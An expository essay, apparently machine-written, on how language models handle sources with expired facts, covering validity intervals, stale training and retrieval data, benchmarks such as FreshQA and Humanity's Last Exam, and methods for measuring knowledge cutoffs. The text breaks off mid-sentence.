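# How language models should use sources whose facts have expired but whose ideas still hold

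## What makes a source out of date, and how old text reaches a model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask these models about shop policies, medical treatment, law and software, and the answers rest on text that other people wrote, sometimes many years ago. Some of that text is no longer accurate, but a document rarely goes out of date all at once. The practical problem is to replace the parts that have expired without losing the rest.

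Suppose an online shop publishes a page about refunds in January 2021. The page explains that a refund repays the purchase price to the card the customer paid with, lists the steps for claiming one (fill in the return form, enclose the receipt, post the item back), and gives customers 30 days to do so. On 1 March 2025 the shop extends the period to 60 days and announces this in a one-line notice. The 2021 page stays online with the wrong deadline, though its explanation of what a refund is and how to claim one is still correct.

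The sentence about 30 days on the 2021 page is an *expired claim*, meaning that it was true when written but no longer is. A document that contains at least one expired claim, as this page does, is a *stale source*. A misprint giving customers 300 days would not be an expired claim, because it was never true. The explanation of what a refund is counts as a *durable claim*, meaning that its truth does not depend on today's date. So does the dated observation "in 2021 the shop allowed 30 days", although it contains the same number as the expired claim. The steps for claiming a refund are harder to classify. They still work after the change to 60 days, but they would expire if the shop redesigned its returns procedure.

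Every claim of this kind has a *validity interval*, the period during which it is true. The interval for the 30-day rule runs from January 2021 to the end of February 2025, and the interval for the 60-day rule begins on 1 March 2025 and has no end yet. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by giving each question a set of answers with start and end dates, (*a*, *t*ₛ, *t*ₑ), and counting answer *a* as correct at time *t* only if *t*ₛ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ₑ.

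The *t* in that formula is the *question date*, the date for which someone wants an answer. It is usually today, but a customer disputing a refusal from August 2024 needs the rule that applied then. For that customer, 30 days is the right answer and the old page is the best source. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) makes the same point about evidence in general, that an unchanged text can be valid at one question date and stale at another.

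*Supersession* is the replacement of one claim by a newer one on the same question. It applies to individual claims, so the one-line notice supersedes only one sentence of the 2021 page. To test whether two claims address the same question, Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, breaks each into a subject, a relation and an object, such as the shop, its refund period and 30 days. A later claim supersedes an earlier one if it has the same subject and relation but a different object. The test assumes that the relation has only one value at a time. That is true of a shop's refund period, but a shop may accept several kinds of card, so a new page about one card does not supersede an old page about another.

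Yadav also borrows a distinction from database design, between the time when a fact is true and the time when someone records it. Either can come first. If the shop announces its new policy in early February, the newest document on the site describes a rule that does not apply until March. If the webmaster posts the policy three weeks late, the newest document is out of date for those three weeks. This is one reason to accept Ahmed and colleagues' argument that a system needs to do more than favour newer documents.

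### Old text in the training data

Old text can reach an answer by two routes. The earlier is *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model. Developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts this stage with post-training, in which developers modify the resulting next-token predictor for useful tasks.

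The collection spans many years, and its parts end at different dates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. About three quarters of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, in 104 batches ending on 31 December 2024. The mathematical web pages end in September 2024, the research papers with LaTeX formatting in April 2023, and the Wikipedia text in March 2023, almost two years before the newest web pages.

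Even these dates are only upper limits. The date of a web crawl is the day a program copied the page, which often differs from the day someone wrote it, as Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) caution in *TiMoE*. A crawl from late 2024 would pick up the 2021 refund page like any other.

Cleaning the data removes some old versions, largely as a side effect. The Olmo 3 developers searched their web data for near-identical documents and kept the most recently crawled member of each group. If the shop had edited its refund page in place, this step might well have deleted the 30-day version, but it would have left forum posts, reviews and shopping guides that repeat the 30-day figure in different wording.

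Developers then usually shuffle the documents, and the training text often carries no date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, noted that training generally ignores when a text was written, even though many facts expire. Zhao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Specialists Learn Faster* that when records about a person arrive in chronological order, neighbouring records mostly agree, because people do not change jobs every week. If the records are shuffled, different values of the same fact can appear close together, and the model has to use the year to tell them apart. If the text contains no year, the model has to rely on other clues in the passage.

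Suppose ten training passages have no such clues and are identical up to the number, which is "30" in seven of them and "60" in three. Training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that followed. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3. These probabilities reflect how often people wrote each number and don't show which number is in force. Dhingra and colleagues call the result averaging. In their example, some texts place a basketball player at one club and some at another, which can leave the model with low confidence in either answer.

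A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without being given a document. This knowledge stops growing when training stops. The *training cutoff* is the latest date covered by the training data. The model's knowledge of a particular subject may reflect an earlier date, called its *effective cutoff*. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares declared cutoffs with the dates that models' behaviour implies.

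Developers can change parametric knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Zhao and Zhu illustrate this with an invented person whose 2020 employer they correct from Google to PepsiCo. They train the model on the corrected sentence until it gives PepsiCo a higher probability than Google. According to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, fine-tuning requires access to the weights, costs more as the amount of data grows, and can damage abilities the model already had.

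A wrong answer alone does not show what a model's weights contain. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can encode both an outdated fact and its replacement and still give the outdated one. Researchers need other ways to find out what a model encodes, and two recur in experiments on this subject.

One is the *log-probability* of an answer, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. In the refund example, "30" has a log-probability of about −0.36 and "60" one of about −1.20. Values nearer zero mean higher probabilities, so "30" is the more probable answer under the model. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so Hossain and colleagues use the average per token instead.

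The other is *activation patching*. While a model processes a question, each layer produces an internal state, a long list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. A researcher might run the model on "What is the refund period?" and then on "As of April 2025, what is the refund period?" They would then copy one layer's state from the dated run into the undated run and check whether the answer changes from 30 to 60. If it does, the copied state contains something that causes the model to give the newer answer.

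### Old text in the search results

The other route is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step adds documents to the model's input before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which combined the knowledge stored in a model's weights with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Tang and colleagues call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its weights do not contain. It is attractive here because the shop can add the 60-day notice to its document store this afternoon, without retraining the model.

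In a common version, an indexing program first splits the documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When a customer asks how long the shop allows for returns, the system converts the question in the same way and puts the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's list into the model's input.

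This comparison ignores time. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of such a policy, amended from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to the question, so the search cannot identify the one that applies. Yadav adds that changing a number is a smaller edit than rewording a sentence. A passage that contradicts an old claim can therefore look more like the original than a passage that agrees with it in different words.

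Many systems add a *re-ranker*, a second step that reorders the search results before the model reads them. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a fast search collects candidates and a slower, more accurate model then rescores each one by processing it together with the question. An ordinary re-ranker does not solve the problem of age, because it scores passages by relevance. In *Re³Rank* (2026), the training labels mark each passage as relevant or not relevant to the question, and both refund passages would count as relevant.

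Retrieved text is only as current as the collection it comes from, and someone has to keep that collection up to date. Xu describes typical company collections as mixtures of authoritative databases, stale wiki pages and year-old chat threads. Ahmed and colleagues found that a stale document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

Even with a good store, the model may not consult it. In newer systems the model often decides whether to search. Some systems ask the model whether it can answer without searching, and search only if it can't, but Tang and colleagues warn that models are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge. A model that would give the 30-day figure with high confidence may never search for the notice that corrects it.

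### Two opposite errors

A system can fail by repeating the expired number from the 2021 page. A customer asks whether it is too late to return a coat that arrived 45 days ago, the system answers that the limit is 30 days, and the customer gives up a refund that the shop would have paid. The customer has little reason to doubt the answer, because it is fluent and may link to a page on the shop's own website that does contain the number.

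The same error is more serious in medicine and law. Ahmed and colleagues list once-standard medical recommendations that the responsible bodies later withdrew or narrowed, including routine beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose heart still pumps normally, and vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Faro and colleagues mention the misuse of antibiotics as one possible result of outdated medical information. In law, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, which had for four decades required courts to defer to federal agencies in many disputes over the meaning of statutes. A legal assistant that repeats the old rule can lead a lawyer to rely on overruled law in court.

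The opposite error is to discard the whole page because part of it has expired. A filter that drops every document older than a year or two is easy to build and removes the 30-day figure, but it also removes the return form, the receipt and the rest of the procedure, none of which appears in the one-line notice. A customer who asks how to claim a refund then gets no answer, or gets steps the model has made up from what other shops do. The customer with the dispute from August 2024 gets no reliable answer either, because the filter has removed the only record of the rule that applied at the time.

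This second failure is harder to notice, because people may complain about a wrong number but rarely about a document they never knew existed. Yadav ran into it when merging similar entries to save space threw away details that later questions needed, and settled on a store in which superseded facts are "retired, not deleted", each keeping its start date, end date and a link to its successor. Ordinary searches skip the retired entries, which remain available for questions about the past. Xu also archives old versions, partly so that an organisation can trace why an answer changed.

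Correcting strongly for either error tends to produce the other, at least while a system accepts or rejects each document as a whole. The customer with the coat wants to know how long the shop allows and what to do next. A good answer needs both the 60-day limit from the notice and the procedure from the 2021 page.

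## Sorting the claims in an old document

The refund page is easy to sort because it is short and only one of its numbers has changed. Research papers, clinical guidelines and software manuals are harder because they mix measurements, definitions and advice in the same paragraph and seldom mark which depend on the date. A person, or a language model with suitable instructions, can work through such a document in four steps.

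1. Split the text into claims that make sense without their neighbours. "We refund your card if you send the item back within 30 days" contains one claim about where the money goes and another about the deadline.
2. Check each claim for a hidden "now". Put two different dates in front of it and ask whether it could be true on one and false on the other.
3. Write down what the claim depends on. The deadline depends on the shop's policy, and the return form depends on how the shop handles parcels. Each dependency suggests an event that would end the claim and a place to look for news of it.
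4. Where the author argues from a figure to a conclusion, replace the figure with a variable and see whether the reasoning still works. Then put in the current value.

Words such as "currently", "latest" and "not yet" show that some claims depend on when they were written, but many other time-dependent claims use the plain present tense. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". The second sentence turns a dated observation about one model into a claim about a changing group, which now includes models that nobody had built in September 2024.

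Suppose the 2021 refund page also advises customers to buy Christmas presents no earlier than 26 November, so that the recipient can still return them on 26 December. The underlying rule is to buy no earlier than *r* days before 26 December, where *r* is the refund period, and it works for any *r*. With a 60-day refund period, the date becomes 27 October, so customers can start shopping a month sooner. A program that deleted every sentence containing an expired number would also have deleted this rule.

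### Classifying by how often the answer changes

Existing classifications could save part of this work. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces FreshQA, a test of 600 questions sorted by how often their answers change. Answers labelled never-changing almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Slow-changing answers typically change over several years, such as the number of vehicle models that Tesla offers. Fast-changing answers typically change within a year, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres board-game prize. The remaining questions have false premises. For example, one is about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play. RecencyQA, a later question set, also deals with how often answers change.

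The results are out of date, but they show that the labels are only a rough guide to where a model will fail. In April 2023, GPT-4 without a search engine correctly answered 64.3% of the never-changing questions and 12.0% of the fast-changing ones under the stricter of two marking schemes. It did worst on the slow-changing questions, whose answers change every few years, with 4.0% correct. When the researchers added search results with their dates to its input, the scores rose to 94.4% for never-changing, 59.2% for fast-changing and 77.6% for slow-changing questions.

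The labels can also expire. Vu and colleagues expected to move questions between groups and stored a date for the next review with each one. Their question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023, but it would become fast-changing if he married again. One question they labeled never-changing is whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer was yes when they wrote it down, but it had been no until the start of that year. Claims that something has already happened are often false for a time and then stay true, so a model can reuse an old "yes" more safely than an old "no".

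In the same experiments, the researchers told models to check whether a question had a valid premise before answering it. GPT-3.5 with search results improved from 36.3% to 59.7% on questions with false premises, but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on questions with valid premises. GPT-4 gained about six points on the false premises and lost about three on the valid ones. An instruction to look for expired claims could plausibly cause a weak model to similarly reject claims that still hold.

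In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) classified relations instead of questions. A relation is *mutable* if its object changes over time, as a footballer's club does, and *immutable* if it does not. They took 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and divided the immutable ones into those with one right answer and those with several at once, such as the countries that border Germany. The relations with several answers served as a control, because in shuffled training text a player with two successive clubs looks much like a country with two neighbours. A model that treats the two cases differently has probably learned something about time.

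The researchers found that six models of the 7-billion-parameter class handled mutable and immutable facts differently. Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for immutable facts with one answer, 0.41 for immutable facts with several and 0.28 for mutable facts. A simple classifier could also detect mutability from the models' internal states, even for relations that were not in its training data. It separated mutable facts from immutable ones with several answers in 74% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. A classifier given only the wording of the query did so in 60%. When the researchers wrote "Imagine that", followed by an altered fact, five of the six models adopted the alteration more often for mutable facts than for immutable facts with one answer.

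The models are old and the test covers only English, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Still, it makes it plausible that a model can help flag the claims most likely to have expired. But a label for a whole relation can miss exceptions. Fierro and colleagues use a country's capital as an example of a relation with one right answer, but capitals can change. West Germany's was Bonn, and Germany's is now Berlin.

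### Classifying by what would overturn the claim

FreshQA and MuLan deal with short facts. A research paper also contains error analyses and conclusions about people, and their age is a poor guide to whether they still hold. In July 2026, Iacono proposed four types of claim for studies of generative AI and asked what kind of event should prompt a second look at each.

| Type of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to change | What to do |
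|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, statements that AI can or cannot do something | High after a major new model or a material change in the test set-up | Name the exact model and date, list newer models, and retest if the conclusion might change |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, tool use, speed, cost | High when the product, the access route or company policy changes | Report the full configuration and the change that would prompt a retest |
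| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of prompts, calibration | Variable, since a pattern may persist when the score changes | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often slower, but still dependent on the model | Keep the model's details and ask whether the effect depends on its abilities |

The types come from an audit of 40 empirical studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. For each study, Iacono counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which authors post before peer review. But some new preprints also tested old models. In three posted on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested had been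 released 455 to 722 days earlier.

In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one tested model family had already released a successor. Only 3 studies clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a newer model, and only 7 identified a model precisely enough to show which build the researchers had used. For the rest, later readers have to guess which build a name like "ChatGPT" referred to.

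These counts come from 40 papers and cannot be generalized to the field. Iacono chose the papers to cover a wide range of tasks, without a fixed search string or a second person to check the coding, and all 40 tested an OpenAI system. Iacono also dated each study by the newest model it tested, which can make a study seem more current than it is if most of the analysis relied on older models. An earlier result does not become wrong just because a newer model is released. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and Iacono does not estimate a rate of decay. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026), which covers more than 18,000 records, is a better source on how widespread the problem is.

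The audit is more useful for its advice, which consists of six reporting practices:

- State which kind of claim the paper makes and how current it needs to be.
- Publish the exact model, settings, tools and dates of the tests.
- When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
- For a sensitive and important claim, choose in advance a small set of decisive cases to rerun on a successor.
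- Leave the original analysis intact and publish any update as a dated addition, even if it reverses the result.
- Name the event or date that will prompt the next review, and write results with their dates.

An author who does this has already written down most of what the four steps try to recover. Iacono applied the practices to the audit itself. Google DeepMind had introduced two more models by 27 July 2026, and Iacono explains in a note that they change none of the calculations, because the calculations depend on publication records and not on model performance. Nobody has yet validated the four types as a guide to expiry or established whether different readers would assign the same claim to the same type.

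### Humanity's Last Exam, claim by claim

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, January 2025) is a harder case for the procedure. It introduced a test of difficult academic questions (HLE) on which the best models at the time did very badly.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) starts from the observation that models already scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, so those tests could no longer measure the best models well. That observation is still true, because later events can't change what models scored then. The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure, so it also applies to any test on which scores get high enough, including HLE itself as scores there rise. The stated ambition has held up less well. The preprint introduced the test as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but the version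 published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), drops "final" and calls the benchmark "expert-level".

Specialists from many fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), each with an answer that a program can mark, and the organisers removed questions that leading models could already answer. This is a dated observation that still holds, though some details have changed. The early abstract gives 3,000 questions and later versions give 2,500. A later revision by Phan and colleagues also puts expert disagreement about the answers at 15.4% and describes an updated version of the test, HLE-Rolling. A wrong answer in the key is an error, like the 300-day misprint, rather than an expired claim. A reader can learn the method from any version but needs a recent one for the questions.

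OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, the highest result on the full set. That is still correct as a record of early 2025, but it no longer describes what AI can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scores 74.2% with tools. Since o1 had worked without tools, the 66-point difference reflects both better models and the use of tools. The organisers had also removed questions that the models of the time could answer, which partly explains those models' low scores. So even in January 2025, 8% was not an estimate of how much expert knowledge a model had.

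The test has changed as well as the models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, describes HLE-Diamond in *AI Model Evaluations* as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of the questions test reasoning, half test knowledge, and models answer them without tools. In October 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the questions differ, the gap between 8% and 68% is not a measure of progress. But the new score does show that tools alone cannot explain the change since 2025.

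Phan and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) summarizes the HLE results as calibration errors above 70% for most models, which means they were usually confident and wrong. The definition of calibration still holds, but the finding of extreme overconfidence cannot apply to Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is right 74.2% of the time. No new measurement is needed to show this. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the model can be overconfident by at most 25.8 points on average. It could be less overconfident than that, or even underconfident.

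*Humanity's Last Exam* also says that calibration error gives a loose indication of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a counterexample: a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. This counterexample would have applied equally in January 2025, so the original claim was weak from the start. Sorting claims by date will not catch mistakes of this kind.

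*Forecast.* The paper says models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. That date has passed, so the sentence is no longer useful as a forecast, but it is still good evidence of what informed people expected at the time. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives 53% for a model released in June 2026 and describes this as the highest score yet recorded. That suggests the forecast was somewhat early, but scores with and without tools differ, and the forecast did not specify which would count. Phan and colleagues also cautioned that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. That caution does not depend on a date and still applies at a score of 74.2%, because evidence that models can do research has to come from research tasks.

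### An argument with an expired premise

The HLE paper mostly reports results. Many old documents use results to recommend something, and there the expired figure can sit in the middle of a good argument. Suppose that a software team wrote a memo advising against handing bug fixes to an AI model. A successful fix is worth *V* to the team, someone has to check every attempt at a cost of *C*, and a proportion *p* of attempts succeed. Delegation pays if

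*p* × *V* > *C*.

The team puts the value at 10 and the checking cost at 5, in whatever unit it likes. For *p* it uses a score from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real problems reported by users of open-source software. Iacono quotes two such scores, both historical: 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for its successor GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They give:

| Model (historical score) | *p* × *V* | Checking cost | Does delegation pay? |
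|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (33.2%) | 3.32 | 5 | No |
| GPT-5 (74.9%) | 7.49 | 5 | Yes |

The rule is the same in both rows and the conclusion flips.

Treating the success rate as a variable also makes it possible to check how much the expired number mattered. Delegation is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C*/*V*, so the conclusion changes only if that ratio lies between the old and new success rates. If the value is 10, the checking cost must be between 3.32 and 7.49. At a checking cost of 2, delegation would have been worthwhile even with GPT-4o, while at 9 the memo's advice would still hold with GPT-5. A quick calculation like this can show that an expired premise makes no difference to the conclusion, in which case there is no need to find an exact replacement.

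Replacing one figure does not make the others current. The checking cost may have changed too, and a benchmark score is only a proxy for the success rate on the team's own code. Iacono notes that the two scores come from tests with different prompts, tools and surrounding software. The rule also assumes that the check catches every bad fix. If undetected bad fixes cost the team an average of *L* per failed attempt, delegation pays only if *p* × *V* − *C* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0. At 74.9%, the simple rule leaves a surplus of 2.49, which an *L* of 10 would eliminate. The memo had this gap from the start, and a reader has to find it by examining the argument, not by updating the figures.

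### Objections to a sharp line

In the examples so far, we have treated definitions and rules as lasting and measurements as going out of date. The philosopher W. V. Quine criticized a similar division in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Philosophers had long separated *analytic* statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("no bachelor is married"), from *synthetic* statements, which are true because of how the world is. Quine argued that nobody had explained the difference without circular reasoning.

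Two expressions can be swapped in ordinary sentences without ever turning a true one false, and still not be synonyms in the way "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are an example, if every animal with one organ also has the other. A swapping test for synonyms can exclude them only by using sentences with the word "necessarily", and Quine held that this word makes sense only to someone who already understands what "analytic" means.

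He also rejected the idea that experience can confirm or refute a statement in isolation from other statements. When a prediction fails, people can give up any one of several assumptions, or keep a favourite statement by changing enough of the others. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic. The same problem arises on a small scale in the delegation memo. If the team delegates at 74.9% and loses money, it can blame the success rate, the checking cost or the rule, and it can't tell from the loss alone which was wrong.

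Quine's argument does rule out any guarantee that a sentence will never need revision, but much of the sorting doesn't require one. "In 2021 the shop allowed 30 days" is durable, although it is an ordinary synthetic statement that new evidence might refute. Quine also thought that some statements are easier to revise than others. He placed some near the edge of our knowledge, where experience bears on them directly, and put logic and mathematics near the centre, where a revision would force many others. The 30-day limit is near the edge because the shop can change it without changing nearly everything else, while multiplication, which the delegation rule relies on, is near the centre.

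In a 1956 reply, "In Defense of a Dogma", H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson pointed out that people largely agree on which new examples to call analytic, which would be strange if there were no distinction at all. That kind of agreement would be enough for sorting documents, but researchers would have to measure whether readers would agree about a long technical paper.

Concepts that change over time cause more trouble, because a reader may not notice the change. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. They estimated that this raised the share of US adults with the condition from about 32% to about 46%, although nobody's blood pressure had changed. An older paper's figure of 32% is correct under the old definition, but a reader who compares it with a newer figure of 46% could conclude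 that high blood pressure had become much more common. Psychiatric diagnoses also change. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing Asperger's disorder separately and made it part of autism spectrum disorder.

A model should therefore check definitions for a hidden "now" too. "In this study, high blood pressure means 140/90 or above" stays true because it only describes how the study used the term. Without "in this study", the sentence may be a claim about the accepted standard. That claim is out of date in the United States, but European cardiologists have kept 140/90, so its truth depends on the place as well as the date.

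Even "a model's score" has changed in meaning since the HLE paper. The 8.0% from 2025 was o1's alone, but a newer score can combine answers from two models. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a score of 55.5% on the text-only HLE questions for Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", a second model that answers when the first declines to. Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in the tests that *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes.

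Even without a sharp line, a reader can decide what to check first by ranking claims by how easily some event could overturn them and how much depends on them. Iacono similarly recommends matching the effort of updating a claim to its sensitivity, its stakes and how widely the author means it to apply. Someone who uses the HLE paper in late 2026 should look up the top score before quoting it and check the questions and answers against the latest version. Before comparing scores, it also helps to check whether they come from one model and whether tools were used. The reader doesn't need to check the definition of calibration unless there is a reason to doubt it.

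## Establishing the date of the source, of the model's knowledge and of today

Someone who opens the 2021 refund page in December 2026 can see that it is almost six years old and suspect that the deadline has changed. A language model needs three dates to suspect the same thing. The date of the source limits what its author could have known. The date when the model's knowledge of the subject ends limits which later changes it could have learned about in training. Today's date, or another date that the question concerns, shows how much time neither the source nor the model's knowledge covers.

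Suppose a model's knowledge of the shop ends in October 2024, and a customer asks about refunds in December 2026. The model has no record of any change to the 30-day rule. If it takes the year to be 2024, the missing record looks like good evidence that the rule still applies. With the right date, the missing record is very weak evidence, because the model has no information about the last 26 months. The shop changed the rule during that time. If the page has no date, the model can't tell whether "30 days" came before or after "60 days".

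### The date of the source

A document can have several dates, because people observe something, write it up, publish it and edit it at different times. The collection date on a search result can mislead, as it can for web crawls in training data. The date that matters for expiry is when somebody last checked the claim, which may be long before publication. For example, three of the July 2026 preprints in Iacono's audit had tested only models that were at least a year old.

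The contents of an undated document can help narrow down when it was written. One undated copy of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, but not Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The copy must therefore date from June or later, and probably from before November. The November limit is less certain because companies are sometimes slow to update their help pages.

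Economic statistics show what can happen when a model learns figures without their dates. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic growth and later revises it, so the right figure depends on the date. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recall economic statistics without a search tool. It recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War but did much worse on growth. Whether they requested first estimates or revised figures, it gave a mixture of the two, which could match neither published number. They suggest that training text often doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of a figure it refers to.

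Crane and colleagues also asked the model when the government had released each statistic. Its answers were often right or off by a few days. When they reworded the prompt to get fewer late dates, they got more early ones. On a typical day, there was a good chance that the model would treat an unpublished figure for at least one major indicator as already available.

### Where the model's knowledge ends

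Developers usually declare one training cutoff for a whole model, but the effective cutoff can vary by subject. In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues measured it with *perplexity*, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that the researchers collected successive versions of the same documents and measured the perplexity of each. If perplexity is low for versions of a document up to 2020 and rises after that, the model's effective cutoff for that document is around 2020, even if the developer declared a different date.

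The effective cutoff was often much earlier than the declared one, for two reasons. New crawls contain old pages, like the 2021 refund page. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, also catches exact copies more easily than copies with small differences, so many old versions of a popular text can survive beside a single current one. Training then favours the old wording, as it favoured "30" in the refund example. The researchers could trace these causes in Olmo because Ai2, which develops it, publishes the training data. They also measured some closed models but could not verify what those models had learned from.

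The perplexity method needs a model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's answers. It has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as when Cinco de Mayo is. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer.

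The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and look for *change points*, where the average shifts abruptly. In a common version of this method, a program divides the sequence into segments and minimises

(sum of squared distances from each segment's mean) + *β* × (number of breaks),

where *β* is a penalty that discourages unnecessary breaks. Take the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. As one segment they have a mean of 1 and a total squared distance of 6. A break in the middle reduces that distance to zero and costs *β*, so the program adds the break if *β* is below 6. Since the number of breaks is not fixed in advance, the method can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

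| Model | Cutoff the developer declares | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Change points in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
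| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

The table shows why asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, though these models date from 2024 and 2025 and their successors have later cutoffs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years earlier than the one OpenAI declares. It also declined only 32.2% of the questions about events after its change point and averaged 0.19 out of 2 on them, so most of its attempts must have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, when it declined 95.1% of the questions. A high refusal rate complicates the measurement because developers can train a model to decline questions about a period that its pretraining data covered.

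Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training. That may be true of some models, but at least eleven models from nine developers have a change point on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers probably did not all end a training stage in the same fortnight. The models may share a source of data, or the questions may get harder at that point. The final change points are more convincing, since they usually come with a sharp rise in refusals and several are within a few months of the declared cutoff.

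An old effective cutoff can affect an answer even when the question doesn't mention time. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, in effect, whether a factory worker with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model answered from older US standards, which tolerate more lead, and didn't mention that they might be out of date. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's declared cutoff of December 2023.

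### What year the model takes it to be

A model's knowledge cutoff is useful only when compared with today's date. Suppose that shops change their refund periods once every four years on average, at a steady rate. The chance that a refund rule is still in force after *g* years without news is then *e*^(−*g*/4). If the cutoff is January 2025 and a user asks about the rule in December 2026, the gap is 23 months and the chance is about 62%. If the model's effective cutoff for that shop is February 2023, the gap is 46 months and the chance falls to 38%. A model that uses its cutoff as today's date will treat the gap as zero and the rule as certain to be in force.

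A model has no clock, but it can get the date from its input or infer one from its training. Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026) that these two dates can differ. They gave models the words "In {year} there" with different years and measured the probabilities of the next word. A model should give "was" a higher probability than "will" after a past year such as 1960, and the reverse after a year in its future.

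The *associative year* is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

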